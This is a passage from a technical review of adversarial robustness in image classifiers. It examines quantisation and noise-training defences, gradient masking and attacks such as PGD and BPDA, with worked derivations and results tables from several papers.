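Zheng and colleagues also had a reason to think that a method that needed less computation might exist. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had pointed out that MNIST has a shortcut. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% have values between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can turn a 0 into 0.3, but the classifier rounds it back to 0. Only the 6% of pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can be pushed across the rounding threshold of 0.5, so the attacker controls at most about 47 of the image's 784 pixels.

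Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues rounded the inputs to a network trained without adversarial examples. Iterative FGSM with full access to the network caused errors on at most 11.4% of images. This is close to the result of PGD training on MNIST, where the network of Mądry and colleagues had 89.3% accuracy, or a 10.7% error rate, under their strongest attack.

A rounding step has no useful derivative, so gradient masking could explain a good score against a gradient attack. There are two reasons to think most of this robustness is real. First, the limit on how many pixels can flip holds for every attack, including those that don't use gradients. Second, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested a network with rounded inputs using many attacks. Some of these worked around the missing derivative in much the same way as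 BPDA, and others used no gradients. The researchers concluded that PGD training on MNIST does "not much better than simple input binarization".

Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* that rounding raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 74.64%, well below the 88.6% that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues had measured. When they combined rounding with adversarial training, they reached 90% accuracy under attack 14 times faster than Mądry and colleagues' method. With the perturbation budget increased from 0.3 to 0.35, the combined method kept 87.13% accuracy, compared with only 34.88% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

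Rounding protects against a narrow class of changes. When Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues rotated each digit by 20 degrees before attacking it, accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and the PGD-trained one. Rotation alone caused errors on fewer than 5% of images. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, both networks fell below 50%. Rounding can also make a network insensitive to changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a toy MNIST classifier that rounds its inputs and resists ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5. Some digits can be altered so that people read them differently, but they still round to the same image as the original, so the classifier confidently gives both versions the original label.

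After rounding succeeded on MNIST, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues wondered why something so simple is so hard to learn through adversarial training. But they knew of no similar trick for ImageNet, where pixel values do not cluster at two extremes. Zheng and colleagues tried to find one.

### From the min-max objective to a sum of gradients

Their derivation starts with a single PGD step on an image xₜ, which adds η·sign(∇ₓL) for a step size η. For a small step, the loss rises by approximately the gradient multiplied by the change, summed over all pixels. If gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i, then

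L(xₜ₊₁) − L(xₜ) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ · η · sign(gᵢ) = η · Σᵢ |gᵢ| = η‖∇ₓL(xₜ)‖₁

A number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so every pixel adds to the loss. For example, with a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and a step size of 0.01, the loss rises by 0.01 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.045. This sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm, which also appeared in the exact solution for linear classifiers.

An attack of T steps repeats this T times. Adding up the increases gives the loss at the end of the attack:

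L(x_T) ≈ L(x₀) + η · ( ‖∇ₓL(x₀)‖₁ + ‖∇ₓL(x₁)‖₁ + … + ‖∇ₓL(x_T₋₁)‖₁ )

PGD adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, so according to the approximation it minimises the ordinary loss on the original image plus a penalty for every steep place the attack passes through.

The approximation treats the loss as a straight line over each step, which is reasonable only if the loss curves little over a distance of η. The sum also ignores the projection that returns the image to the budget. Seven steps of 2/255, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, add up to 14/255, but the budget is only 8/255. The projection may undo some of that movement, and the sum then overstates how far the loss can rise.

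Rewriting the objective does not by itself save any computation. The penalty applies to points on the attack's path, and finding them means running the attack. Training on the penalty directly would also mean differentiating a gradient, which requires extra passes through the network. Zheng and colleagues avoided both steps by aiming to make the gradient close to zero almost everywhere in the space of images, so that it would hardly matter which path an attack takes.

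### The soft-quantisation layer

Hard rounding would make the gradient zero almost everywhere, but it has sudden jumps where the slope is infinite, and Zheng and colleagues expected these to make training unstable. They used a smooth staircase instead. Such a function S acts on each pixel value separately, and one can write it as an average of K S-shaped curves:

S(x) = (1/K) · Σᵢ σ(α(x − tᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

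The sigmoid function σ rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from large negative to large positive values. The thresholds t₁ to t_K are spread between 0 and 1, and S goes up by 1/K at each one. With K = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, S is a softened version of rounding to black or white. With K = 2, it pushes values towards 0, 0.5 or 1. The steps get steeper as the sharpness α increases, and S approaches hard quantisation as α grows without limit.

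The slope of the staircase is

S′(x) = (α/K) · Σᵢ σ(α(x − tᵢ)) · (1 − σ(α(x − tᵢ)))

Each term is largest at its threshold, where it equals α/(4K), and falls off exponentially on either side. Zheng and colleagues used K = 1 and α = 1,000 for MNIST, so the slope is 250 at 0.5 but only about 0.000002 at 0.52.

If F is the ordinary network behind the layer, the whole classifier computes F(S(x)). By the chain rule, the loss gradient at a pixel is S′ at that pixel multiplied by the gradient that F passes back. S′ is practically zero unless the pixel lies almost exactly on a threshold, so the loss gradient is practically zero too. The layer therefore makes the gradient penalty small over nearly the whole input space without anyone computing it.

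### What the noise was for

The penalty still has to be small in the narrow bands around the thresholds, where the layer makes gradients steeper instead of flatter. To achieve this, Zheng and colleagues added a random number, drawn uniformly from a fixed range, to every pixel at each training step and trained the network to give the original label.

If an MNIST pixel has a value of 0.4 and the noise ranges from −0.3 to +0.3, the noisy value exceeds 0.5 about a third of the time. The network behind the layer then receives the pixel as white, and otherwise as black, so it has to learn to classify the digit correctly either way. Only pixels with values near 0.5 flip like this. A pixel at 0 or 1 never crosses the threshold, and the layer removes its noise almost completely.

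Zheng and colleagues supported this with a short argument about gradients. They consider an image near a steep band and assume that there is a point x₀ nearby that the network classifies correctly with almost no loss. The loss at any noisy copy x′ of the image then equals the gradient added up along a path between the two points:

L(x′) ≈ ∫ ∇ₓL · dx, along a path from x₀ to x′

Training on x′ lowers the left-hand side. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it also makes the gradients along the way small, but this doesn't strictly follow, because a steep rise and an equally steep fall cancel out in the sum. The argument is more convincing when training covers many noisy copies, since the loss then has to be low at many points along the way.

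The method resembles stability training, an earlier technique that also uses noisy images but adds a penalty when the network's outputs on the clean and noisy versions differ. Zheng and colleagues left out that penalty to save computation.

### Choosing the number of steps

A low K, meaning few steps, reduces accuracy because the layer discards much of the image. Raising K until the quantised picture looks almost like the original creates more steep places for an attacker to use.

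An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push a pixel value across a threshold only if the value starts within 8/255 of the threshold. That band covers about 6% of the range of values. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph were spread evenly, about 13% of them would be within reach of a threshold for K = 2, and 25% for K = 4. On MNIST, only 6% of pixels are within reach even with a budget nearly ten times as large, because few have mid-range values. Using fewer steps puts fewer pixels within reach, but each crossing moves the quantised value by 1/K, which is a larger change when K is small.

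Zheng and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that raising K improved accuracy on clean images but made the network less robust. Making the steps a hundred times sharper also reduced robustness slightly, which they took as weak evidence that very steep gradients destabilise training. Their main CIFAR-10 results use K = 2, but the appendix with these tests recommends K = 4.

### The reported results

Zheng and colleagues evaluated the finished networks with two white-box attacks. One was ordinary PGD on the complete network, including the layer. Because they knew that the layer makes gradients vanish, they also ran an attack they called BPDA. Unlike BPDA proper, which keeps the real defence in the forward pass, their version used PGD to find adversarial examples for the network without the layer, F, and then gave these images to the complete network. They did not average over random draws, since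 the network uses no randomness at test time.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network behind the layer | Small convolutional network | Residual network | Inception v3, already trained |
| Steps in the layer (K) | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Noise in training | ±0.3 | ±16/255 | ±8/255 |
| Attack budget (ℓ∞) | 0.3 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Attack steps | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 98.49% | 78.01% | 32.58% |
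| Accuracy under their BPDA | 87.32% | 34.43% | 22.58% |
| PGD-trained network for comparison | about 92.5% | about 45% | none |
| Training time | about 5 minutes | 9 hours | under 2 days |
| Time for PGD training | about 2 hours | over 3 days | over 1,500 days (estimated) |

The PGD-trained networks came from Mądry's group and have no quantisation layer to remove, so the two attacks are the same for them. Their accuracies come from *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, in which Zheng and colleagues measured them with 100 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 instead of 20. The ImageNet accuracies count only the network's top choice among the thousand classes.

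On MNIST, the network trained with soft quantisation and noisy images scored nearly six points higher than the PGD-trained network under ordinary PGD. A network with the same soft quantisation layer, but trained without noise, also beat the PGD-trained network by a smaller margin. Under the second attack, the noise-trained network scored about five points lower than the PGD-trained one at the full budget of 0.3, and slightly higher at budgets below 0.1. It trained 24 times faster than the PGD-trained network.

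The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, at about 11 points under the second attack, and training was at least eight times faster. Zheng and colleagues believed this was the second-best white-box result on CIFAR-10, behind only PGD training, among all defences from two leading 2018 conferences, ICLR and the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR).

For ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues added the layer to an existing Inception network and continued its training on noisy images. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 77.98% to 73.44%. The original network scored 5.97% under ordinary PGD, and the new one scored 22.58% under the second attack, a gain of about 17 points. Top-5 accuracy under these attacks, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring ones, rose much more, from 10.46% to 65.58%. There was no PGD-trained network to compare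 with, because Zheng and colleagues considered training one infeasible and knew of no public one. They claimed to be the first to have fine-tuned a robust ImageNet network within two days.

### What Zheng and colleagues conceded

Zheng and colleagues described their method as "comparable to PGD adversarial training in most cases", but acknowledged that its accuracy left room for improvement. They also named the layer as the main cause of gradient masking in their network, which is why they ran the second attack.

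They designed and tested the method only for gradient-based ℓ∞ attacks. They wrote that both their networks and PGD-trained ones seemed vulnerable to attacks that may change individual pixels by more than the ℓ∞ budget, such as the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, which looks for the adversarial example with the smallest Euclidean distance from the original, and EAD, which favours changes to a few pixels. Such an attack can push a pixel across a threshold from much further away.

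They suggested that a better layer might place its steps according to how pixel values are distributed in the dataset. They also suggested that training could include FGSM examples, which take far less computation to generate than PGD examples. Adding these examples would probably have kept much of the time saving, but it would have meant abandoning the claim that noisy natural images are enough.

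## Did the soft-quantisation result hold, and what have later quantisation defences shown?

Tianhang Zheng withdrew *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* on 19 October 2018 without giving a reason in the public notice, so the withdrawal does not show whether the method works. But the paper's argument and experiments both have serious gaps that readers can check for themselves. Other researchers' later experiments with quantisation defences help to separate the effect of the rounding from that of the noise.

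### Flat steps still have edges

Zheng and colleagues wanted the loss gradient to be close to zero almost everywhere because they assumed an attacker could then raise the loss only slightly. That would follow if the slope changed gradually, but a staircase function rises only in narrow jumps, and the slope between them doesn't indicate how near or how high the next jump is.

The soft-quantisation network for CIFAR-10 used K = 2 and α = 25,500, with steps at 0.25 and 0.75. At a pixel value of 0.24, just below the first step, the slope is about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient penalty there is also zero. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the pixel to 0.271, which changes the layer's output from 0 to 0.5, about 16 times the change in the input.

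PGD misses the jump for the same reason. With α this large, nearly all of each rise occurs within a band 0.0004 wide, about a tenth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. A typical attack step of 2/255 is about twenty times wider. PGD gets no useful gradient from the pixel unless it happens to land inside the band.

One might reply that few pixels lie near a step. If pixel values were spread evenly, about one in eight would be within reach. But each of those pixels now moves much further than it could before, and a short calculation shows that the two effects cancel. Suppose the network behind the layer simply computes a weighted sum, and the attacker wants a certain pixel to rise. Without the layer, it rises by ε. With K sharp steps, it rises only if its value is less than ε below a step, which has a probability of Kε, and it then rises by 1/K. The average rise is

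Kε · (1/K) = ε

For a linear classifier and evenly spread pixel values, the attacker has as much influence on average with the quantisation layer as without it, regardless of the number of steps.

MNIST is an exception to this result because its pixel values are unevenly spread. At most 6% of pixels can cross the threshold at a budget of 0.3, so the average change after rounding is at most 0.06, compared with up to 0.3 on the raw pixels. This gap is a property of the dataset, and the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues also relied on it, since its first layer had learned to compare single pixels with thresholds.

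Photographs have no such gap, so most of the protection on CIFAR-10 had to come from training on noise. A deep network isn't linear and might learn to tolerate a few hundred large changes, but random noise is very unlikely to include the worst combinations of them. An attacker can choose which of about 385 values, an eighth of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, to push across a step. That gives about 10¹¹⁶ combinations for a single image, while the whole training run used about ten million noisy images.

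### What 34% on CIFAR-10 is worth

The 78.01% accuracy that Zheng and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 under ordinary PGD is not evidence of robustness, because the layer masks gradients. Their second attack, on the network without the layer, reduced accuracy to 34.43%. The gap of almost 44 points is a typical sign of masking, because the attack that ignored part of the defence lowered accuracy far more than the one that used all of it.

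The second attack was also weaker than it should have been. The network behind the layer had been trained only on quantised images, in which almost every value is close to 0, 0.5 or 1, but the attack computed its gradients on unquantised images, unlike any the network was trained on. BPDA proper would have computed them on the quantised images the network actually receives, so the attacker would have known whether raising or lowering each pixel does more harm.

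Zheng and colleagues also used a short attack, stopping after 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps, as many as each needed to converge.

So 34.43% is only an upper bound on the true figure, as is the 22.58% on ImageNet. On MNIST, the 87.32% that survived the second attack is close to the 88.6% that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues had measured for plain rounding. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differed, but it suggests that the noise added little to the effect of rounding.

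### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, a closely related defence, had failed months before Zheng and colleagues posted their paper. It replaces each pixel value with a row of l digits, where the k-th digit is 1 if the value exceeds k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The average of those digits is 0.6, which is what a ten-step staircase function with sharp edges would output. Soft quantisation smooths that average, while thermometer encoding passes the digits to the network separately.

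Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow designed thermometer encoding hoping to break up the linear behaviour that Goodfellow had blamed for adversarial examples. Ordinary PGD cannot run on the encoding's discrete digits, so they wrote an attack that searches among encodings. Under that attack, a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training kept 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced each digit's sudden switch with a gradual ramp when they computed gradients. Accuracy fell to 0% at the same budget and to 1% at half of it. They found no measurable improvement over a standard network.

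Buckman and his co-authors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, using seven steps of their special attack to make the training examples. They reported 80% accuracy, which would still be a record today. Their own tests suggested that this figure was too high, since examples crafted on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut the accuracy to 67%. BPDA cut it to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues blame the training attack, which was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one. In this case, quantisation made adversarial training worse by weakening the search for adversarial examples.

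### When rounding makes the change larger

Engineers also quantise networks to save memory and computation, by storing the networks' internal values with fewer bits. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that this made networks more vulnerable to small perturbations, although one might expect it to remove them. On CIFAR-10, two networks with 5-bit internal values lost almost no clean accuracy, but under FGSM with a budget of 8/255 they scored 25.3 and 9.2 percentage points lower than their full-precision versions.

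To see why, Lin and colleagues took 128 test images and their adversarial versions and compared the values after the first layer of a network. They measured the distance between the clean values A and the attacked values A′ relative to the size of A:

D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

They then rounded both sets of values to 3 bits and measured again. Rounding brought the two sets closer together at budgets up to about 3/255 and pushed them further apart at larger ones. Rounding usually removes a small disturbance because the value stays within the same rounding interval, but a larger disturbance often moves the value into the next interval, and rounding then enlarges the change to a full interval. The problem is worse in deeper layers because disturbances tend to grow as they pass through a network. Lin and colleagues call this the error amplification effect.

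Their experiments concern internal values, and they describe rounding the input image as an effective defence, citing earlier work that tested it. But the same rounding can turn a small change to the pixel at 0.24 into a jump from 0 to 0.5. Quantisation shrinks or enlarges a change depending on how large the change is compared with the distance to the next rounding edge.

To stop the disturbance from growing, Lin and colleagues added a training penalty that limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. Quantisation then no longer reduced robustness. A Wide ResNet with one-bit internal values scored 43.2% under attack, compared with 41.8% for the full-precision version. The gain is small, and the penalty contributed more to it than the rounding did.

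They also re-implemented a 2018 defence by Rakin and colleagues that quantised internal values using the tanh function. The defence caused severe gradient masking during adversarial training. Under black-box attack, the defended network was no more robust than a full-precision network, and was sometimes less robust.

### Quantising only during training

If the quantisation layer hides the gradients, one option is to quantise images only during training, as Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues (2020) do in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*. The trained network takes unquantised images and contains nothing that would stop PGD from computing a useful gradient.

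They describe each pixel by its eight binary digits. The leading digits carry the coarse picture and the last ones only fine detail, which is also where small perturbations mostly live. Training should therefore teach the network to rely on the coarse picture. For CIFAR-10, they make a coarse copy of each image in three moves:

1. Add random noise of up to 8 grey levels to every pixel.
2. Set the last five binary digits to zero, which rounds the value down to a multiple of 32.
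3. Add 16, so that the result lies in the middle of its interval.

A pixel of 100, for instance, becomes 112 three times out of four, and 80 when the noise takes it below 96. Because of the noise, pixels near the edge between two intervals don't always fall on the same side.

The network then learns from the loss

L = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖₂²

Here q(x) is the coarse copy, f(x) is the network's predicted probabilities, and g(x) is the raw scores used to compute them. The second term penalises the network for scoring an image and its coarse copy differently, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Addepalli and colleagues raise λ in stages so that the network can learn to classify before the penalty becomes severe.

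Addepalli and colleagues tested the result with up to 1,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. They also tried coarse copies made by rounding alone, and copies made by adding noise alone.

| Training method (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 1,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Consistency penalty, rounding only | 82.6% | 30.1% |
| Consistency penalty, noise only | 82.6% | 31.9% |
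| Consistency penalty, noise and rounding | 82.4% | 34.4% |
| One-step adversarial training with a penalty | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.7% | 47.0% |

This is much better evidence than Zheng and colleagues had for an almost identical number. Going from 50 to 1,000 attack steps changed the accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. On a sample of 1,000 images, 1,000 random restarts lowered it from 35.6% to 34.9%. An attack that maximised the method's own training loss did no better than PGD. Random restarts did expose a weakness in a variant that measured the score differences with the ℓ1 norm. This variant looked better at first, with 92.1% clean accuracy and 35.9% under 1,000-step PGD, but 100 restarts cut its accuracy on the sample from 37.5% to 24.8%. Addepalli and colleagues concluded that it was masking gradients.

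A classifier can therefore gain substantial robustness on CIFAR-10 without training on adversarial examples. But rounding gives only 2.5 points more robustness than noise does with the same penalty, so most of the gain comes from penalising inconsistent scores. The method also loses as much clean accuracy as PGD training does, while giving about 13 points less robustness.

The defence's remaining advantage is speed. PGD training took 3.7 times as long per pass through the data on CIFAR-10 and 14 times as long on MNIST, where it uses more attack steps. But one-step adversarial training took less than twice as long as the defence on CIFAR-10 and was over 11 points more robust. PGD training was also more robust than the defence on MNIST (94.1% against 85.7%) and on ImageNet (43.43% against 32.91%, under an attack that had to produce a particular wrong label). Addepalli and colleagues say in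 their abstract that adversarial training still gives the best results.

### Noise and rounding at test time

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, instead proposed a defence that works on any existing classifier without changing its training. The defence adds Gaussian noise to each pixel of the image, then replaces the pixel with the nearest of a few colours. It picks those colours afresh for each image from a noisy sample of the image's pixels, favouring colours that are far apart.

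Choosing the colours this way addresses the main weakness of fixed quantisation levels. If most pixels in an image are close to one of the chosen colours, few lie near a boundary between colours, and the image becomes a little more like an MNIST digit. For the remaining pixels, the noise makes the choice of colour random, so a small push to a pixel halfway between two colours changes the odds only slightly instead of flipping the outcome.

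To evaluate the defence, Zhang and Liang built a smooth version that mixes nearby colours instead of picking one. They ran PGD on that version, averaging 100 gradients at each step to account for the randomness, and tested both the smooth and original versions on the resulting images. They used the same approach on older defences, with 1,000 ImageNet images and an Inception-ResNet classifier.

| Defence added to the same classifier | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
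|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding each colour channel to 2 bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| JPEG compression | 22.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Gaussian noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Randomised discretisation | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, plain rounding adds about one point of accuracy, much as the calculation for linear classifiers would suggest. Noise alone adds more, and combining it with discretisation adds another 18 points. Without noise, the discretised classifier scored very low. When Zhang and Liang replaced the image's own colours with eight fixed ones, the smooth version's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 30.5% to 15.9%, so the placement of the edges between colours matters.

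JPEG compression also quantises images, but it rounds spatial frequencies instead of pixels. *Countering Adversarial Examples Combining Input Transformation and Noisy Training* (2021) pairs a redesigned JPEG quantisation table with noisy training, an approach similar to the one Zheng and colleagues proposed. A convincing test of this defence would need BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues had used to defeat ordinary JPEG compression.

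The attack on randomised discretisation was limited because it ran for only ten steps and the examples for the sharp version came from its smooth stand-in. Reassuringly, the smooth version scored about the same when attacked directly, 28.3% at 4/255. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) combined BPDA with averaging over random draws to attack a similar defence, which adds random noise before reducing the number of colour levels. On 100 ImageNet images, the attack still produced confident errors, but it needed a normalised ℓ2 change of more than 0.025, compared with less than 0.02 for defences without randomness.

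Zhang and Liang also proved a guarantee. Because the defence is random, each image leads to a range of possible outputs. Define the margin as the probability of the correct label minus that of the likeliest wrong one. Then, for an image x and its altered version x′,

margin(x′) ≥ margin(x) − √(2D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of randomised images. It measures how easily someone could tell, from the noisy output alone, which image went in. If the outputs are nearly indistinguishable, no classifier can treat them very differently, whatever attack produced x′. If the margin stays positive, running the defence many times and taking the most frequent label gives the right answer with high probability.

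Unfortunately, D grows with the number of pixels. For noise alone, with standard deviation σ, it can be as large as

D = (number of pixel values) · ε² / (2σ²)

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values. With σ = 32 grey levels and a change of one grey level, D is about 131. No margin can exceed 1, so the guarantee is useless unless D is below 0.5. Discretisation cuts the bound to about a third, which is still far too high. The guarantee on ImageNet therefore covers only changes of less than a tenth of a grey level, smaller than an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, which has far fewer pixels, it covers a useful range.

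### Rounding patches instead of pixels

Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, extended the idea to small patches. They drew on data compression, where quantising many values together is more efficient than quantising each alone. Their stronger method slides a window across the image one pixel at a time to collect overlapping patches. It uses k-means to cluster noisy versions of these patches, then replaces each patch with the nearest cluster centre. Because every pixel belongs to several patches, its final value is a weighted average of its values in the replacement patches, with more weight given to replacements that are closer to the original patches.

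Dong and Mao put this in front of a ResNet-18 they had trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They compared it with adversarially trained networks of the same type and with Zhang and Liang's method, all under 20-step PGD attacks.

| Defence (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 85.51% | 58.65% | 22.08% |
| TRADES | 78.59% | 47.39% | 21.95% |
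| Randomised discretisation, 10 colours | 82.64% | 19.77% | 3.54% |
| Sliding patches of 4 by 4 pixels | 77.57% | 68.04% | 62.04% |

If the last row is right, PGD adversarial training is unnecessary. At 8/255, Dong and Mao's patch defence comes within a few points of the best network on RobustBench in early 2024, even though its classifier was never trained on attacked images.

There are good reasons to doubt the patch defence's result. Doubling the perturbation budget cuts the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks by more than half but lowers the patch defence's by only six points, which is a familiar sign of gradient masking. The defence also has two of the three known causes of obfuscated gradients, since k-means cluster assignments change abruptly and the noise makes each gradient a single random sample. A 20-step PGD score is informative only if the attack overcomes both, which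 would require using BPDA for the clustering and averaging gradients over many noise draws at each step.

Dong and Mao offer theoretical support based on the same inequality that Zhang and Liang used. However, they estimate the divergence numerically instead of proving a bound on it, so an untested attack could still succeed.

Dong and Mao's low scores for randomised discretisation also need care. The method had looked promising on ImageNet, but with 20 or 25 colours instead of ten, it kept less than 4% accuracy at 8/255. Dong and Mao set the noise in their own CIFAR-10 defences to 4 grey levels, whereas Zhang and Liang had used 32 for randomised discretisation on ImageNet. If Dong and Mao also tested the older method with the weaker noise, they removed much of the noise that had made it work.

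## Why does training on random noise alone protect so little?

Training on random noise alone protects a network much less than PGD training does, even though noise contributed more robustness than rounding in several of the quantisation defences. Noise is an obvious substitute for an attack because it takes almost no computation to draw, and Cheng, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (2021). Their CIFAR-10 network, with Gaussian noise as its only protection, kept 9.46% accuracy under 100-step PGD at a budget of 0.03. The same type of network kept 36.29% after PGD training and 0.1% after ordinary training.

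### The average change and the worst change

Take a linear score that adds up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the score by 3,072ε. Now replace the attack with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε. The noise on each value has a variance of ε²/3, and the variances of independent draws add up, so the standard deviation of the score is

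√(3,072 · ε²/3) = 32ε

The attack moves the score 96 times as far as typical noise does, because random changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out, while the attacker's changes all move the score in the same direction. A random draw with even a tenth of the attack's effect would be 9.6 standard deviations from the mean, which happens less than once in 10²¹ draws.

For an image with n values, the ratio is √(3n), which is about 48 for MNIST and about 900 for an ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels. Stronger noise could in principle close the gap, but to match an attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the noise would have to range from −3 to +3, on pixels whose values only run from 0 to 1.

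### What noise training penalises

The same cancellation affects the training loss. For a small change δ, a Taylor expansion gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here gᵢ is the loss gradient at pixel i. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, and Hᵢⱼ measures how the slope at pixel i changes when pixel j changes. Suppose δ is random noise with mean zero and variance s², independent from pixel to pixel. On average, every term gᵢδᵢ is zero, and so is every product of two different pixels. Only the squares remain, each with an average of s²:

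E[L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + ½ s² · Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ

The sum of the Hᵢᵢ, called the trace of the Hessian, measures the loss's total curvature. Training on slightly noisy images therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on that curvature. Christopher Bishop published a similar analysis in 1995.

An attacker exploits the gradient term, which averaging over the noise removes. As Zheng and colleagues derive, a step of size ε along the gradient's sign raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. Uniform noise over the same range adds, on average, only ε²/6 times the Hessian's trace, which is much smaller when ε is small. The trace can also be close to zero where the loss is steep, because upward curvature along some pixels can cancel downward curvature along others.

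There is a further weakness in classifiers built from ReLU units, whose scores are linear in the pixels close to any given image. With two classes, let w be the gradient of the margin and p the probability that the network gives to the right class. Then the trace is

Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = p(1 − p) · Σᵢ wᵢ²

When the network is confident, p(1 − p) is nearly zero, and the penalty almost disappears however large w is.

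Suppose that all 3,072 weights have size 0.1 and that an image has a margin of 5, so the classifier assigns the right answer a probability of 99.3% and the loss is 0.0067. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 raises the loss by an average of 0.00003, about half a percent. An attack with the same limit lowers the margin by 9.6, which flips the prediction and raises the loss to 4.65. Training on noise would therefore barely change this classifier, even though it fails under attack.

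### Errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error

The Taylor argument covers only small noise, but a classifier can also be trained on noise much larger than the attack budget. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated how much training on larger noise should help if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat.

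Let d be the ℓ2 distance from a clean image to a flat boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d, so

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself is far longer, since its typical length is σ√n, or about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier can therefore survive 99% of random changes of length 5.5 and still fail under a chosen change less than a twentieth as long.

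By the same formula, a network tested at σ = 0.1 could misclassify only about one in 3.5 million noisy images if the boundary is to move out to 0.5, a common ℓ2 budget. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on about ten million noisy images, in 200 passes through the data. At that error rate, a network would have about three mistakes to learn from in the whole training run.

Larger noise relaxes the requirement. At σ = 0.25, an error rate of 2.3% is enough for a distance of 0.5. But Ford and colleagues found that a network trained and tested at this noise level correctly classified 99.4% of noisy training images and only 62.2% of noisy test images, so it had overfitted, much as adversarially trained networks do.

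The usual ℓ∞ budget is harder still. A change of 8/255 to every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and if the boundary is flat and depends equally on all pixels, the attacker can use all of that length. Putting the boundary out of reach with a 1% error rate would take noise with σ = 0.75, which would bury the picture. (Classifying by majority vote over many noisy copies at test time turns the same link between noise and distance into a proof, for ℓ2 budgets.)

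### How well real networks fit the flat-boundary model

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the relation holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. They tested ordinary networks and networks trained on Gaussian noise, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, along with the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts.

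On average, noise training and PGD training each increased both the noise level that a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and PGD training had the larger effect on distance. The PGD-trained network also departed furthest from the flat-boundary line, with errors further away than expected from its performance in noise. The distances should be treated with some caution because PGD finds only an upper limit, and Ford and colleagues stopped the search at a distance of 1.

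The results were similarly split on a benchmark of everyday image corruptions. On CIFAR-10 images with shot noise, a kind of graininess, the ordinary network scored 59.3%, the PGD-trained network 82.8%, and the network trained on mild Gaussian noise 91.8%. On blurred images, the PGD-trained network scored 82.1% and the noise-trained network 74.2%, slightly below the ordinary network.

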